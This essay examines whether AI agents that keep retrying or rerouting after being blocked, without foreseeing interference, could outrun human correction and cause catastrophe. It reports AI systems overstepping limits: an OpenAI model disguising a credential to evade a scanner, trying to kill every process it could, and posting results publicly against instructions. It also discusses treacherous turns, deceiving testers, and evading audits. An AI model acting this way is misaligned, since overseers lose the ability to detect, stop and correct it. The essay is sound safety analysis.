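# Whether reactive persistence alone, without anticipatory planning, could lead to AI catastrophe

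## What is reactive persistence, and what would count as a catastrophe?

An AI agent is a program, now usually a large language model with access to tools, that works through a task in many steps. It runs a command, reads the output and picks the next command. It often meets obstacles, such as a website that is down, an expired password or a security rule that blocks a connection. Reactive persistence means continuing towards the goal after meeting such an obstacle, by retrying or finding another route, without having predicted the obstacle.

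Much of the worry about AI catastrophe concerns a different sort of system, one that foresees human correction and acts early to prevent it. In the best-known version, the "treacherous turn", an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns on people once they can no longer stop it. On this view, a misaligned system (one that doesn't behave as people wanted) becomes impossible to correct because it has foresight. If it had none, people would keep finding its faults and fixing them. The rival suggestion is that many fast agents, none of them anticipating interference, could do damage faster than people can correct it, and that some of the damage might last. The question became less theoretical in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though how much those agents foresaw needs separate discussion.

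### One refusal, three agents

Suppose a company has an agent prepare its quarterly sales report. The agent requests the file of sales figures from a shared drive, but the drive's permission system denies it access.

The first version of the agent sends the request again, and goes on sending it, perhaps all night. *Just Do It!?* (2025) records a real agent doing something close to this. The task was to find a YouTube video uploaded "46 years ago", which cannot exist, since YouTube dates from 2005. The agent, running on Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4, sorted the videos by upload date and then scrolled endlessly. (The match is loose: nobody had refused it anything.)

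The second version looks for another route. It searches the network and finds last month's copy in a colleague's folder, a nightly backup, or a different account whose password is stored in a configuration file. Some of these routes are innocent, but others defeat the purpose of the refusal. An agent can meet the definition of reactive persistence without telling them apart.

The third version copied the file on Monday because it expected a refusal on Thursday, so the refusal made no difference. This is anticipatory prevention, in which an agent predicts interference and acts beforehand so that it fails or never happens.

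An agent that routinely copies every file it opens would also have its copy on Thursday, and from the outside it would look the same as an agent that made the copy because it predicted losing access. To tell them apart, someone would have to vary the warning signs. If the agent starts copying when it has notice that its access will end, and stops when it has no such notice, then prediction is causing the copying. A language model's written reasoning is weaker evidence, because it may leave out what caused the choice.

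### Foresight about the task and foresight about interference

The second version may still be good at planning. Before it requested the file, it may have drawn up a forty-step plan, estimated how long each step would take and worked out which tables to join first. These predictions may be very good, but they are all about the task. The agent doesn't expect anyone or anything to interfere. "Reactive" refers only to that missing expectation and implies little about general ability. The definition leaves open whether a highly capable agent could continue to lack it.

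An agent might write "if the drive refuses, use the backup" into its plan, then do nothing about a refusal until it happens. This is an in-between case, because the agent has predicted the block but hasn't tried to prevent it. It seems best to keep the strict definition, which excludes this agent because it made a prediction. The other side of the argument considers such anticipation decisive, and counting the agent as reactive would make it too easy to show that reactive persistence alone could lead to catastrophe.

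Overseer-modelling means representing what an overseer knows, wants or will do, and using that to choose actions. An overseer is a person, organisation or automated system that checks an agent and can stop it. Overseer-modelling often accompanies anticipatory prevention, but each can occur without the other. For example, an agent that copies the file because it expects the disk to fail prevents an interruption without modelling an overseer. An agent that arranges the figures by region because it predicts the finance director will want them that way is modelling an overseer, but it isn't preventing an interruption.

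It also matters whether the overseer that the agent models is a person or only software, such as a timer. The third version might have made its copy because permissions on the drive lapse every Thursday. Or it might have read an email in which an administrator proposed to cut off its access, and inferred what she would do next. The act is the same in both cases, but only the second requires a model of a person.

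A real case shows why the two need separate entries. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model trained to work on its own for very long periods. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one task it attempted to recover other systems' private solutions, and an automated scanner blocked the attempt after detecting a login credential. The model then disguised the credential so that the scanner would not recognise it. This second attempt began as a reaction to the block, but it was also anticipatory, because the model predicted the scanner's next check and arranged to pass it. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model was trying to get past a human as well, and it openly told the user in its comments that it was circumventing the scanner.

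| What the agent did | Did it predict interference? | Did it act beforehand? | Which overseer did it model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated the request | No | No | None |
| Found another route after the refusal | No | No | None |
| Copied the file because permissions lapse on Thursdays | Yes | Yes | An automated check |
| Copied the file because an administrator meant to end its access | Yes | Yes | A person |
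| Disguised a credential after a scanner had blocked it once | Only after the first block | Yes, on the second attempt | An automated check |

"Persistence" has other meanings in writing about agents. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) distinguishes six, including remembering a conversation, resuming a paused task, storing learned skills and keeping credentials after the original job ends. None of these means continuing to try after being blocked, though keeping credentials could make that behavior worse because the agent can still use them.

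Developers can't simply train the trait away. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) points out that an agent that gives up at the first setback is useless for any long project. According to the paper, the error is treating a human instruction to stop or change course as one more obstacle. An agent can make that error without foresight, and the second version makes it whenever it works around a refusal that was a person's deliberate decision.

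### Where the distinction comes from

The distinction between the first two versions dates back at least to William James's 1890 textbook, *The Principles of Psychology* (James, 1918). James observed that iron filings fly towards a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card forever and never go round it. Romeo, finding a wall between himself and Juliet, climbs it or goes round. The filings follow a fixed path and reach the magnet only if nothing happens to block them, whereas Romeo has a fixed end and can change his path without limit. James drew the same contrast between air bubbles and a frog, each trapped under an upturned jar of water. The bubbles stay lodged beneath the glass, while the frog explores until it comes down and out under the rim.

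James took reaching a fixed end by varied means as the mark of a mind. He also reported experiments suggesting that this ability may need little machinery. The physiologist Goltz found that frogs without their cerebral hemispheres would often still find their way out from under the glass. Neither Romeo nor the frog prepares for the obstacle. Romeo doesn't hide a ladder in the garden in case somebody builds a wall. James's contrast separates only the first version from the second.

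Prediction enters the discussion with *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943). According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's unsuccessful wartime attempt to build a device that would forecast where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. The paper became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. The philosopher Taylor examined it in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* and called it "highly original and provocative".

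The paper classifies behaviour by how an object's output relates to its input, whatever the object is made of. Purposeful behaviour is directed towards a final condition. Some purposeful behaviour uses feedback, meaning that signals from the goal correct the movement while it is under way. A frog's strike at a fly does not use feedback, because the strike is over before any correction could reach the muscles. Feedback behaviour can be predictive or non-predictive. An amoeba follows whatever source it reacts to, and there is no evidence that it predicts where a moving source will go. A bloodhound following a trail doesn't predict either. A cat chasing a mouse does, since it runs towards where the mouse will be. The paper calls this first-order prediction. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires second-order prediction, because the thrower must foresee the paths of both the stone and the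 target.

The cat predicts what its goal, the mouse, will do, but it does not predict that somebody will pull it off the mouse. A cat that first made sure the dog was shut in the kitchen would be nearer to the third version of the file-seeking agent. So an agent can rank high on the 1943 scale, foreseeing many moving parts of its task, and still be reactive about interference. The modern literature on purpose also allows for this. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* gives two classical criteria for a goal-directed system: it holds to its goal under disturbance, and it adapts its actions (and where necessary its goals) to do so. Neither criterion requires the system to expect the disturbance.

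Rosenblueth and colleagues also noticed that corrections based on feedback can make an error grow. A machine steering towards a moving light may overshoot, receive a stronger signal to turn back, overshoot further the other way, and swing wider each time until it misses the light.

Psychologists have since drawn a similar distinction within a single person. Braver (2012), in *The variable nature of cognitive control*, separates proactive control, which anticipates and prevents interference, from reactive control, which detects and resolves it after it starts. "Interference" there means mental distraction, so this is only an analogy. In one experiment he describes, volunteers did a memory task in which confusing test items were either rare or frequent. Activity in the prefrontal cortex rose after a confusing item appeared when such items were rare, but rose beforehand, on every trial, when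 they were frequent. Making interference likely thus led people to anticipate it rather than just react to it. Something similar could plausibly happen with software agents, since an agent that has met the same refusal fifty times has the information it needs to expect another. It may therefore be safer to call a particular episode reactive than to call the agent itself reactive.

### The four stages of human correction

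People correct a faulty agent by noticing that something is wrong, understanding what it is, stopping it and repairing the damage. Human correction means this whole sequence, including the tools people use for it, such as logs, monitoring programs, backups and off switches.

OpenAI staff noticed unwanted behaviour in a long-running model during limited, monitored use and paused access. They then built new tests from the failures they had seen and found, among other things, that their models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs. They trained the model further, added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions and can pause it, and restored limited access. They paused access before they understood most of the problem, which is often sensible, but doing so requires an off switch that works even when nobody has yet explained the fault.

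Each stage can fail on its own. Noticing is hard when every step looks acceptable and only the sequence is objectionable, as OpenAI concluded from the disguised credential. Stopping can fail if the agent disables the tools for stopping it, even without hostile intent. In a milder incident at OpenAI, the model found its commands hanging and issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on that machine. The command timed out, but if it had succeeded, it would also have killed any monitoring program running there under the same permission.

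Repair can fail even when everything else goes well. An OpenAI model was taking part in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, with instructions to post its results only to an internal channel. It spent an hour finding a hole in its restrictions, then posted the results on the public contest page. OpenAI quickly closed the posting, but other contestants had already read it and could not be made to forget the method. Six successive record-setting entries cite the posting.

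### Large, irrecoverable, catastrophic

The leaked contest result could not be undone, but it did little or no harm. The size of a harm is separate from its permanence, and arguments about AI risk go wrong when people confuse the two.

*Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) offers two senses in which a harm can be irreversible. The first concerns options. When people don't yet know how bad a harm will be, it is worth giving something up now to keep the ability to act later. The second concerns things that nothing else can replace, such as an extinct species. Both are narrower than the sense in which every loss is irreversible because time runs one way, which is too broad to be useful. In that sense, even someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working suffers an irreversible loss of working hours. Sunstein also separates what is irreversible from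 what is merely difficult and expensive to reverse, and this distinction is the important one for AI agents. Damage is irrecoverable if no later human effort could repair it. A month of failed payments across a continent would do enormous damage that was mostly recoverable with enough work, while erasing the only copy of a small museum's archive would be irrecoverable.

Catastrophe here means mass death or a lasting loss of humanity's ability to direct its own affairs. A ruined company, a national blackout, a stolen database or a temporary loss of control over human affairs does not qualify, however much harm it does. Mass death counts even if the surviving society can rebuild, because the deaths themselves are irreversible.

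Whether reactive persistence could lead to catastrophe therefore depends on two questions. The first is whether agents can create faults faster than people can correct them. Correction capacity is the number of separate faults that people can notice, understand and fix in a given time. If agents create new faults faster than that, the backlog grows. But a million bad actions may share a single cause, and then one repair, called a common-cause fix, addresses them all.

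The other question is whether the result can be permanent. Even a long backlog might shrink once somebody switches the agents off. The damage will last if the failure is self-sustaining, meaning that it continues after the event that triggered it has ended, or if the agents have destroyed something that people cannot rebuild.

A yes to one question doesn't imply a yes to the other. Agents could overwhelm a company's engineers for a month but cause only damage that the engineers could eventually repair. A single agent could delete an irreplaceable record in a second, without having to outpace anyone. Mass death might require a yes only to the first question, if agents had access to something lethal and stayed ahead of correction for long enough. A lasting loss of human control requires a yes to both. Reactive persistence alone would have caused the catastrophe only if no necessary step depended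 on an agent anticipating interference.

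## Why might only foresight make misalignment irrecoverable?

Many writers on AI risk would expect at least one necessary step to depend on anticipation. Part of the reason is how engineering usually goes. Aircraft crash, investigators find out why, and later aircraft are safer, which is possible partly because a wreck does nothing to mislead the investigators. An agent that never expects interference looks like one more machine of that kind. Laid out in steps, the case runs as follows:

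1. A reactive agent does nothing to conceal its fault, so the fault shows the first time something blocks the agent.
2. People notice the fault.
3. They can stop the agent, change it and try again, because it has done nothing in advance to prevent them.
4. Each round of correction leaves less to correct.
5. The total harm therefore stays bounded, well short of catastrophe.
6. Only an agent that foresees correction, and so hides, copies itself or disables the means of correction beforehand, can take away the next try.

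If all of this holds, misalignment becomes irrecoverable only through foresight. The list is a reconstruction from several writers, who disagree about how much danger there is.

### The writers behind the premises

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith comes closest to stating the whole argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He notes that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't try to stay, whereas a capable agent that wanted power would try to resist containment and might be cleverer than the people containing it. A system that doesn't seek power can still do a lot of harm, but only as much as its existing power allows, and it won't fight to keep that power once people move to stop it. He therefore finds it "much harder to see why humans would fail to notice, contain, and correct" the problem in time. This is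 a judgement about plausibility, and he spends only a paragraph on it because his subject is systems that do seek power.

The systems that worry Carlsmith have three properties. They have advanced capabilities, meaning that they outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as hacking, science or persuasion. They plan, using a model of the world to choose actions that serve their objectives. They also have strategic awareness, meaning that their models represent with reasonable accuracy what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people. Such a system could predict about as well as a person what would happen if it tried to stop humans from turning it off, and it would use that prediction in its plans. Carlsmith excludes AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, because it models only the game.

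These are conditions for one version of the risk, and Carlsmith says there are others. In a footnote, he leaves open an argument that relies less on planning and more on how trained behaviour carries over to new situations, though he thinks the case is strongest with planning in it. His argument also allows for enormous harm that people later correct. In one step, misaligned systems collectively do more than $1 trillion of damage, and a separate step follows in which their power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly everyone. He estimated the probability of all the steps happening by 2070 at about 5 percent, and raised it to more than 10 percent in 2022.

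The idea that foresight removes the chance to correct a misaligned system owes most to Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) named the treacherous turn. If a misaligned system understands that being released would get it more of what it wants, it has a reason to pass the tests required for release. Once it can deceive better than its testers can detect, passing is weak evidence that it is aligned. Carlsmith adds, citing a scenario of Bostrom's, that the safety record may even improve as systems become more capable, since better forecasters avoid the misbehaviour that people would catch. Developers might then conclude that the early failures came from a lack of intelligence and that greater intelligence had fixed them. This deception requires prediction, because a system has no reason to fake a good result if it can't anticipate how testers would respond to a bad one.

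Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a different reason why developers might not get another try. His 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster (MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, publishes an edited version) centers on what he calls the first critical try. He argues that developers can learn from weak systems because they survive the failures, but that at some level of capability a misaligned system kills everyone, leaving nobody to learn. He thinks that with unlimited retries, people would find out within a century which ideas work, and he attributes practically all of the lethality to the lack of retries.

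Foresight does figure in his wider picture, since he expects a misaligned system to give no sign of misalignment until it is nearly certain of winning. But a failed critical try is final because everyone is dead. In one of his examples, the operators have explicitly authorised the system to build nanotechnology, so it doesn't have to deceive anyone or escape. The first critical try therefore supports the claim that some errors allow no second attempt, but if anything it counts against the claim that only foresight produces such errors.

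### Carlsmith's conditions in 2025

Carlsmith returned to the subject in February 2025, in the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He now thinks that he and others had moved too quickly from "power would be useful to this system" to "this system will seek power". Carlsmith keeps planning and awareness as conditions and adds more. The system's plans have to drive what it does, it has to stick with a plan long enough to carry it out, and the options it considers have to include going rogue. It must care about outcomes far enough ahead for the power to be of use. (An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task may not have time to hack its way to extra computing power, however handy that would be.)

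Going rogue must also look better to the system, on balance, than behaving. Carlsmith's example is an employee who thinks she has a 50% chance of getting away with stealing $10 million from her company. Whether she tries depends on how content she is with her job, how much she wants the money, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how much she fears getting caught.

The conditions have become stricter, and they are no more compatible with catastrophe without foresight than before. But this isn't new evidence against such a catastrophe, because these are conditions for seeking power, and prediction is part of what Carlsmith means by that. In his earlier *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, a system counts as trying to take over only if it chooses a plan partly because it predicts that the plan will help it take over. By that definition, a purely reactive agent never attempts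 a takeover, but it might still kill a great many people or leave the survivors unable to run their own affairs.

In the 2025 essay, Carlsmith softens the idea of a first critical try. The essay describes a "global vulnerability condition", in which failures to control AI systems have a non-trivial chance of leading to a full and irrecoverable loss of control. If the vulnerability is only local, people can make mistakes and try again, provided they catch the behaviour. Even under global vulnerability, if the chance of total loss is fairly low, people will probably get another try and can learn from the attempts that fail.

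### Does the fault show, and does anyone look?

In the earlier example, an agent is denied access to the shared drive at two in the morning and finds last month's sales figures in a colleague's folder instead. By nine, its report is in the manager's inbox. The drive's log contains one denied request among thousands. The agent hid nothing, but because the report looks fine, the manager has no reason to check how the agent got the figures.

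The fault may also take a long time to appear. A tendency to work around refusals has no effect until there is a refusal, so a company could run the agent for a year on systems where it has every permission it needs without discovering the tendency. As Carlsmith observes, a system can behave well throughout testing without any pretence, then encounter inputs and opportunities in use that the tests never covered. If a security update tightened permissions across the company overnight, every copy of the agent would meet its first refusal the same morning, and the company would have had no earlier warning from any of them.

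*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, describes ways that trial and correction can break down, most of which involve no deception by the AI. In one, someone asks a future language model to design a cheap fusion generator to power a house, builds it, finds that it works and publishes the plans. The design could easily be turned into a bomb, and the model would have revealed this if asked, but the person never thought to ask. Wentworth's historical example is leaded petrol. Engines ran more smoothly on it, but only a large-scale test lasting decades would have revealed the harm to people, and widespread use of the fuel became roughly that test.

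People can fail to understand a danger even when someone warns them about it. Wentworth imagines a medieval lord watching a technologist make gunpowder from dung, coal and sulfur. One AI adviser warns the lord that the powder will explode, while another tells him that the ceremony lets people see distant places. He would need an enormous amount of background knowledge to judge between them, and the experiment that would settle the question is itself dangerous, because it involves mixing explosives in his own yard.

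Reactive persistence is an easier problem than these in one respect. Unlike leaded petrol, an agent that runs into an obstacle often leaves a record of it, which a company can find if it decides to look. OpenAI, for example, built new tests from the failures it had seen in its long-running model. The first two premises therefore seem reasonable for an organisation that keeps good logs and reads them, but doubtful for one that judges its agents by whether the report arrives.

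### Can people stop an agent that keeps trying?

Carlsmith's optimism about systems that don't seek power depends on their not resisting when people intervene, but an agent with reactive persistence may resist. If it treats a revoked password as an obstacle, it will look for another password and may end up with more access than before. It can gain power and keep it against people's wishes without having planned to do either. That puts it somewhere between the two kinds of system Carlsmith contrasts, and his paragraph doesn't settle this case.

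A defender of the foresight argument can reply that this agent resists only after someone has acted against it. When an administrator revokes its password and sees it return with a different one, she learns that it resists. She can then revoke every credential at once or cut the power, and the agent will have made no preparations against either. This seems right for one agent and one attentive administrator. It is less clearly right if the agent completes its next ten attempts before she has read about the first, but that objection is about speed and needs separate treatment.

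An agent can also damage the tools used to correct it by accident, as the OpenAI model could have done when it tried to clear its hung commands by killing every process it could. Foresight would let an agent target those tools deliberately. Such an accident disables a monitor only if it happens to hit the right program, and a reactive agent has no particular reason to go after a second monitor on another machine.

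### Do repairs leave less to repair?

The claim that harm stays bounded depends partly on how much each correction reduces harm and how fast deployment grows. Suppose that a faulty agent does $10 million of harm before its operators first correct it, and that each correction halves the harm in the following round. The total approaches $20 million, however many rounds there are. If each correction removes only a tenth, the total approaches $100 million. Harm is bounded in both cases, but a bound is reassuring only if it is low. Now suppose that each correction still removes a tenth of each agent's harm, but the company also doubles the number of agents between rounds. Each round then does 1.8 times as much harm as the one before, and the total grows without limit for as long as the doubling continues.

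Some repairs make a fault harder to see without removing it. Wentworth tells of a software executive who pays developers to reduce error messages on his dashboard, so they make the software fail silently. Wentworth thinks that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training an AI towards behaviour that people rate well, has the same defect. It removes some faults, but those that raters systematically overlook survive, and training can favour them. Similarly, Carlsmith argues that developers who penalise the lies they catch may teach a system to avoid only the lies that people can catch.

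The same could happen with the sales agent. If its developers penalise it each time somebody spots it in a colleague's folder, it could stop using folders and start using backups, which nobody checks. Wentworth calls this method "uniquely terrible" among alignment schemes. That may be too harsh, since he grants that it will probably fix some problems in the short term, and his essay uses analogies and doesn't measure how many faults the method fixes for each one it hides.

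Carlsmith relays a case from the researcher Luke Muehlhauser in which Charles Ofria, a computer scientist, wanted to limit how fast digital organisms replicated in a simulation of evolution. After each mutation, the program paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop replicating while they were in it. Ofria then randomised the inputs to make the test harder to recognise. In response, the organisms evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their replication only some of the time, so some passed the test and replicated faster outside it.

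Mutation and selection in that simulation produced, without any foresight, the same behaviour that foresight produces in a treacherous turn, and the behaviour survived two rounds of correction. This is a real problem for the premise that only a system that foresees correction will hide from it. It gives less support to the idea that reactive persistence is dangerous, because the organisms inherited the behaviour before the test began and so weren't reacting to a block. A catastrophe that came about this way would show that foresight isn't necessary, but would leave open whether reactive persistence is enough.

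More optimistic writers still think repair by trial and error works only under certain conditions. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, an October 2025 reply to Wentworth, considers whether developers could move in careful steps from a somewhat powerful AI, already more or less under human control, to one that fully accepts correction. Even so, it concludes that trying to build a superintelligence of this sort would be reckless and would probably fail.

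### Other ways to lose the next try

A catastrophe that kills enough people leaves no chance to try again, whether or not the agent foresaw it. Carlsmith compares the safety standards for a bridge with those for storing an engineered virus that could kill almost everyone. Nobody expects a bridge to withstand a nuclear attack, but the storage facility should. If an agent somehow released such a virus while working around a refusal, the harm would be irrecoverable even if the agent had acted openly. It is hard to say whether an agent without foresight could ever be capable enough to cause such a release.

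People can also notice a fault, understand it and leave it uncorrected. Carlsmith's example is climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, the subject reached the highest levels of government in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s. More than thirty years later, the problem was still getting worse. Carbon dioxide does not plan, although the people who expect to lose from cutting emissions do. Carlsmith allows that AI harms might be more immediate and easier to trace to a culprit, but he also thinks competition could push developers to keep using systems they know to be faulty, because careful developers would fall behind.

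### Institutions as correctors

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight Institute at Columbia University, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a more hopeful view of how societies handle faulty technology. They discuss accidents, misalignment, arms races and misuse, and recommend resilience as the overarching approach to catastrophic risk. Roughly, a resilient society can absorb failures and recover from them, so it doesn't depend on preventing every one. They also warn that drastic measures, taken on the assumption that superintelligent AI will be hard to control, could make matters much worse. In slides based on the paper, Narayanan says of readiness for catastrophic risks that "We have work to do but we're on track," and he expects AI's transformative effects to unfold over decades.

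This would give the foresight argument what it most needs, a reason to expect that people will correct visible faults. The administrator reading her logs would then be the first of many overseers. Carlsmith gives examples of how others respond to failures. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX cost an estimated $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. High-profile nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power, plausibly more than was good for them. He expects serious AI failures to bring recalls, new laws and perhaps international agreements, and thinks these could well be enough to avert catastrophe.

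Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they think is the median outcome and don't attach probabilities. A catastrophe would be an unusual outcome almost by definition, so someone could accept their whole picture of the median and still agree with Carlsmith's 10 percent. The timescale also matters, because institutions that take years to investigate an accident and write a rule do well when a technology spreads over decades. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to them, concedes that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies.

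Wentworth considers the same objection from the other direction. Large organisations hide problems from themselves all the time, and humanity is still here. He answers that it was hard to wipe out the species with twentieth-century capabilities. That explains past survival but doesn't show that the future will be different. The two sides therefore disagree about how much damage a fault can do before institutions deal with it. A fault in the sales agent can do very little, but one in an agent that runs a power grid or laboratory could do more.

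### What foresight adds at every stage

Misalignment could probably become irrecoverable without foresight, because selection can also hide a fault, and a lethal enough accident would be irrecoverable even if the fault had not been hidden. Foresight still makes all four stages of human correction harder, and the difference can be large.

Misalignment is harder to notice in an agent that can anticipate audits. If an agent breaks a rule in 1 percent of its actions, whether or not anyone is watching, and auditors check 500 actions at random, the chance that they see no violation is 0.99 to the power of 500, or about 0.7 percent. An agent that recognises which actions the auditors will check, and behaves during those, passes every time, even if they check 5,000. More auditing helps catch the first agent, but to catch the second, people need to find a way of checking that it doesn't expect.

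Foresight makes misalignment harder to understand because the agent can make the evidence misleading. A reactive agent's record of denied requests and second attempts accurately shows what it did. But an agent that expects an investigation can arrange for the record to suggest a broken permission system, and engineers will then spend their time fixing the wrong problem.

Carlsmith sees the greatest contrast in how hard the AI is to stop. A laboratory that notices an AI trying to open a Bitcoin wallet can shut it down. A system that has already copied itself to an unknown number of computers is far harder to remove, and he suggests that in an extreme case people might have to shut down the internet or destroy every existing computer to get rid of it. Foresight also makes damage harder to repair. A reactive agent may destroy a backup that happens to be in its way, but an agent that expects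 the operators to restore from backup has a reason to find and destroy it first.

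## How could agents that never look ahead outrun human correction?

An agent without foresight can't do any of this deliberately, but it may still act much faster than the people who correct it. Norbert Wiener, who co-wrote the 1943 paper on purpose, came to think that speed alone could defeat human control. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he rejected the idea that people can interfere with a machine whenever they like because they built it. He granted that people might eventually understand any machine, but argued that it might finish its task before they did, and their criticism would then come too late to matter.

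An off switch doesn't solve this, because the operator also has to know when to use it. Wiener compares the problem to ataxia, a disorder in which a patient's muscles may be sound but send back no information about their position, so he can't stand up. In the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy sets a broom to carrying water, and his master returns just in time to save him from drowning. Wiener says that if the boy had had to look up the stopping charm in his master's library, he might have drowned before he found it.

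Neither the broom nor Wiener's other example, a bottle factory, expects anyone to interfere. The factory's program maximises output, and by the time the owner learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier, the unsold stock has bankrupted him. The factory isn't even especially fast. It ruins him because the bottles pile up more quickly than news about them reaches him. Wiener's sharpest warning is about action "so fast and irrevocable that we have not the data to intervene" before it is over. (The same article contains a different worry, closer to the foresight argument, in which intelligent machines come to direct their owners as clever Greek slaves must often have directed their Roman masters. The point about speed doesn't depend on it.)

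Arthur Samuel, who had written a checkers program at IBM that learned to beat him, replied in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). Its apparent intentions, he argued, are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer specified.

Samuel may well be right about where a machine's intentions come from, but that doesn't tell us whether people can correct the machine in time. When the sales agent searches a colleague's folder, it has this sort of subsidiary intention, derived from the manager's request for a report, yet the manager finds out only after the search, if at all.

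*Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a *Fortune* article, reports Samuel's explanation of why he kept losing to his checkers program. The program used nothing that a person couldn't know, but its memory, accuracy and speed let it do in seconds a "detailed but unimaginative analysis" that would take a person years. Commenting on Wiener's work two decades after their exchange, Samuel (1981) said computers were a million times faster than the brain but still called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified". Pessimists Archive, a newsletter about past alarms over technology, also says that Wiener's prophecies did not come true.

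So speed can't be sufficient. One thing that ordinary programs usually lacked was a way to carry on after a refusal. A payroll program that can't open its file normally prints an error and stops, and it makes little difference how fast it was running. (Some older programs did keep retrying or copying themselves, with bad results, and they deserve their own discussion.)

### When somebody closes a route

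A search that meets a prohibition tends to find the closest option the prohibition doesn't cover, which Yudkowsky calls the "nearest unblocked strategy". *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry on the reference site Arbital, illustrates this with an AI whose goal is to make people happy. As the AI becomes more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin. The programmers notice and add a penalty for this, and after the next improvement the AI plans to give people cocaine. When they penalise every drug on the official list, it considers inventing a new one. Later it plans to build a separate machine to administer the heroin, then to pay humans to do it, then to run advertisements that persuade people to take it.

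Each penalty removes one plan but not what made it attractive, so the next-best plan is likely to be similar.

The entry gives three conditions for this to keep happening. First, a search that is blocked at one option may come across a similar option that meets the same standard. Second, the setting is too complicated for anyone to list all the similar options. In noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), a programmer who forbids the centre square can check the other eight and be sure that none is equivalent to it, but nobody can do that for every chemical that might act like heroin. Third, the people setting the rules can't state exactly what they value, since otherwise they could exclude everything bad in one instruction.

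Arbital mainly discusses programmers who revise an AI's goals between versions, whereas the sales agent is refused in the middle of a task. Still, the first condition fits the agent well. The agent's standard is "a file containing the sales figures". The shared drive is closed, so it tests the next candidate, last month's copy in a colleague's folder, which meets the standard. The agent only has to compare options with the standard until one works. It doesn't need to have predicted the first refusal or to predict whether there will be another.

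One commenter on the entry doubts that the problem will arise, because reasonable people can already see that an AI that maximises something subject to a list of exceptions is a hopeless design, and won't try to build one. This seems a fair objection to the happiness story. It is weaker against the sales agent, because a company's computer security already consists largely of restrictions on particular folders and accounts, most of which administrators set up without AI in mind. An agent given a simple task would operate under all of these restrictions, and the list is incomplete.

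Arbital suggests the opposite arrangement, in which people list what the AI may do and forbid everything else. A company could let the sales agent read only one folder and write only one file. If the agent couldn't open that folder, it would have nowhere else to look and the report would be late, so companies that want their reports on time may not choose this arrangement.

In the happiness story, the programmers catch every bad plan before the AI carries it out, until the AI becomes capable enough that they can no longer edit it against its will. Only then does it settle on altering people's brains directly. Search alone would not produce this ending. If ten thousand such systems were all trying things at once, whether the programmers could still keep up would depend partly on how fast bad plans appeared and how fast the programmers could catch them.

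### Counting attempts and repairs

The numbers from here on are illustrative. Nobody measured them, and their use is in showing which quantities matter and how much.

Call it a breach when an agent gets past a restriction that it should have respected. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and that attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on another. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one breach is therefore:

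1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a breach, an agent that makes 100 attempts a day has about a 1 percent chance of a breach each day. The chance reaches one half after roughly 6,900 attempts, which take this agent 69 days. Ten thousand such agents make a million attempts a day, so they reach 6,900 in about ten minutes.

Better security lowers *p*, but enough attempts can still make a breach likely. If *p* fell to 1 in 100 million, the same agents would have only a 1 percent chance of any breach on a given day, but about a 97 percent chance over a year.

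A single breach isn't a crisis if people can deal with it. The more useful quantity for correction is the backlog. With *N* agents making *r* attempts a day each, breaches arrive at an average of *N* × *r* × *p* a day. If people can close *c* of them a day, the backlog grows each day by:

*Nrp* − *c*

In the example, 10,000 agents each make 100 attempts a day, and 1 in 10,000 attempts causes a breach, so there are 100 breaches a day. A team that closes 20 a day falls behind by 80 a day and has 2,400 open breaches after 30 days. Even if all the agents stopped then, the team would need another 120 days to clear them. If it works through them oldest first, a breach that happens on day 30 stays open for about four months, and an exposed password can lead to much more harm in that time than in an afternoon.

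| Change to the example | New breaches a day | Closed a day | Effect on the backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 20 | Grows by 80 a day |
| Twice as many people making repairs | 100 | 40 | Grows by 60 a day |
| Half as many agents | 50 | 20 | Grows by 30 a day |
| A limit of 10 attempts a day for each agent | 10 | Up to 20 | Shrinks by 10 a day |
| *p* falls to 1 in a million | 1 | Up to 20 | Shrinks by 19 a day |

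Doubling the team would help the company little, while limiting attempts would help a great deal and might take one change to a setting. The example also suggests how an organisation could get into trouble without noticing. With 2,000 agents, there would be 20 breaches a day, and the team would roughly keep up. The company could then buy more agents in a week, but hiring and training more people might take months.

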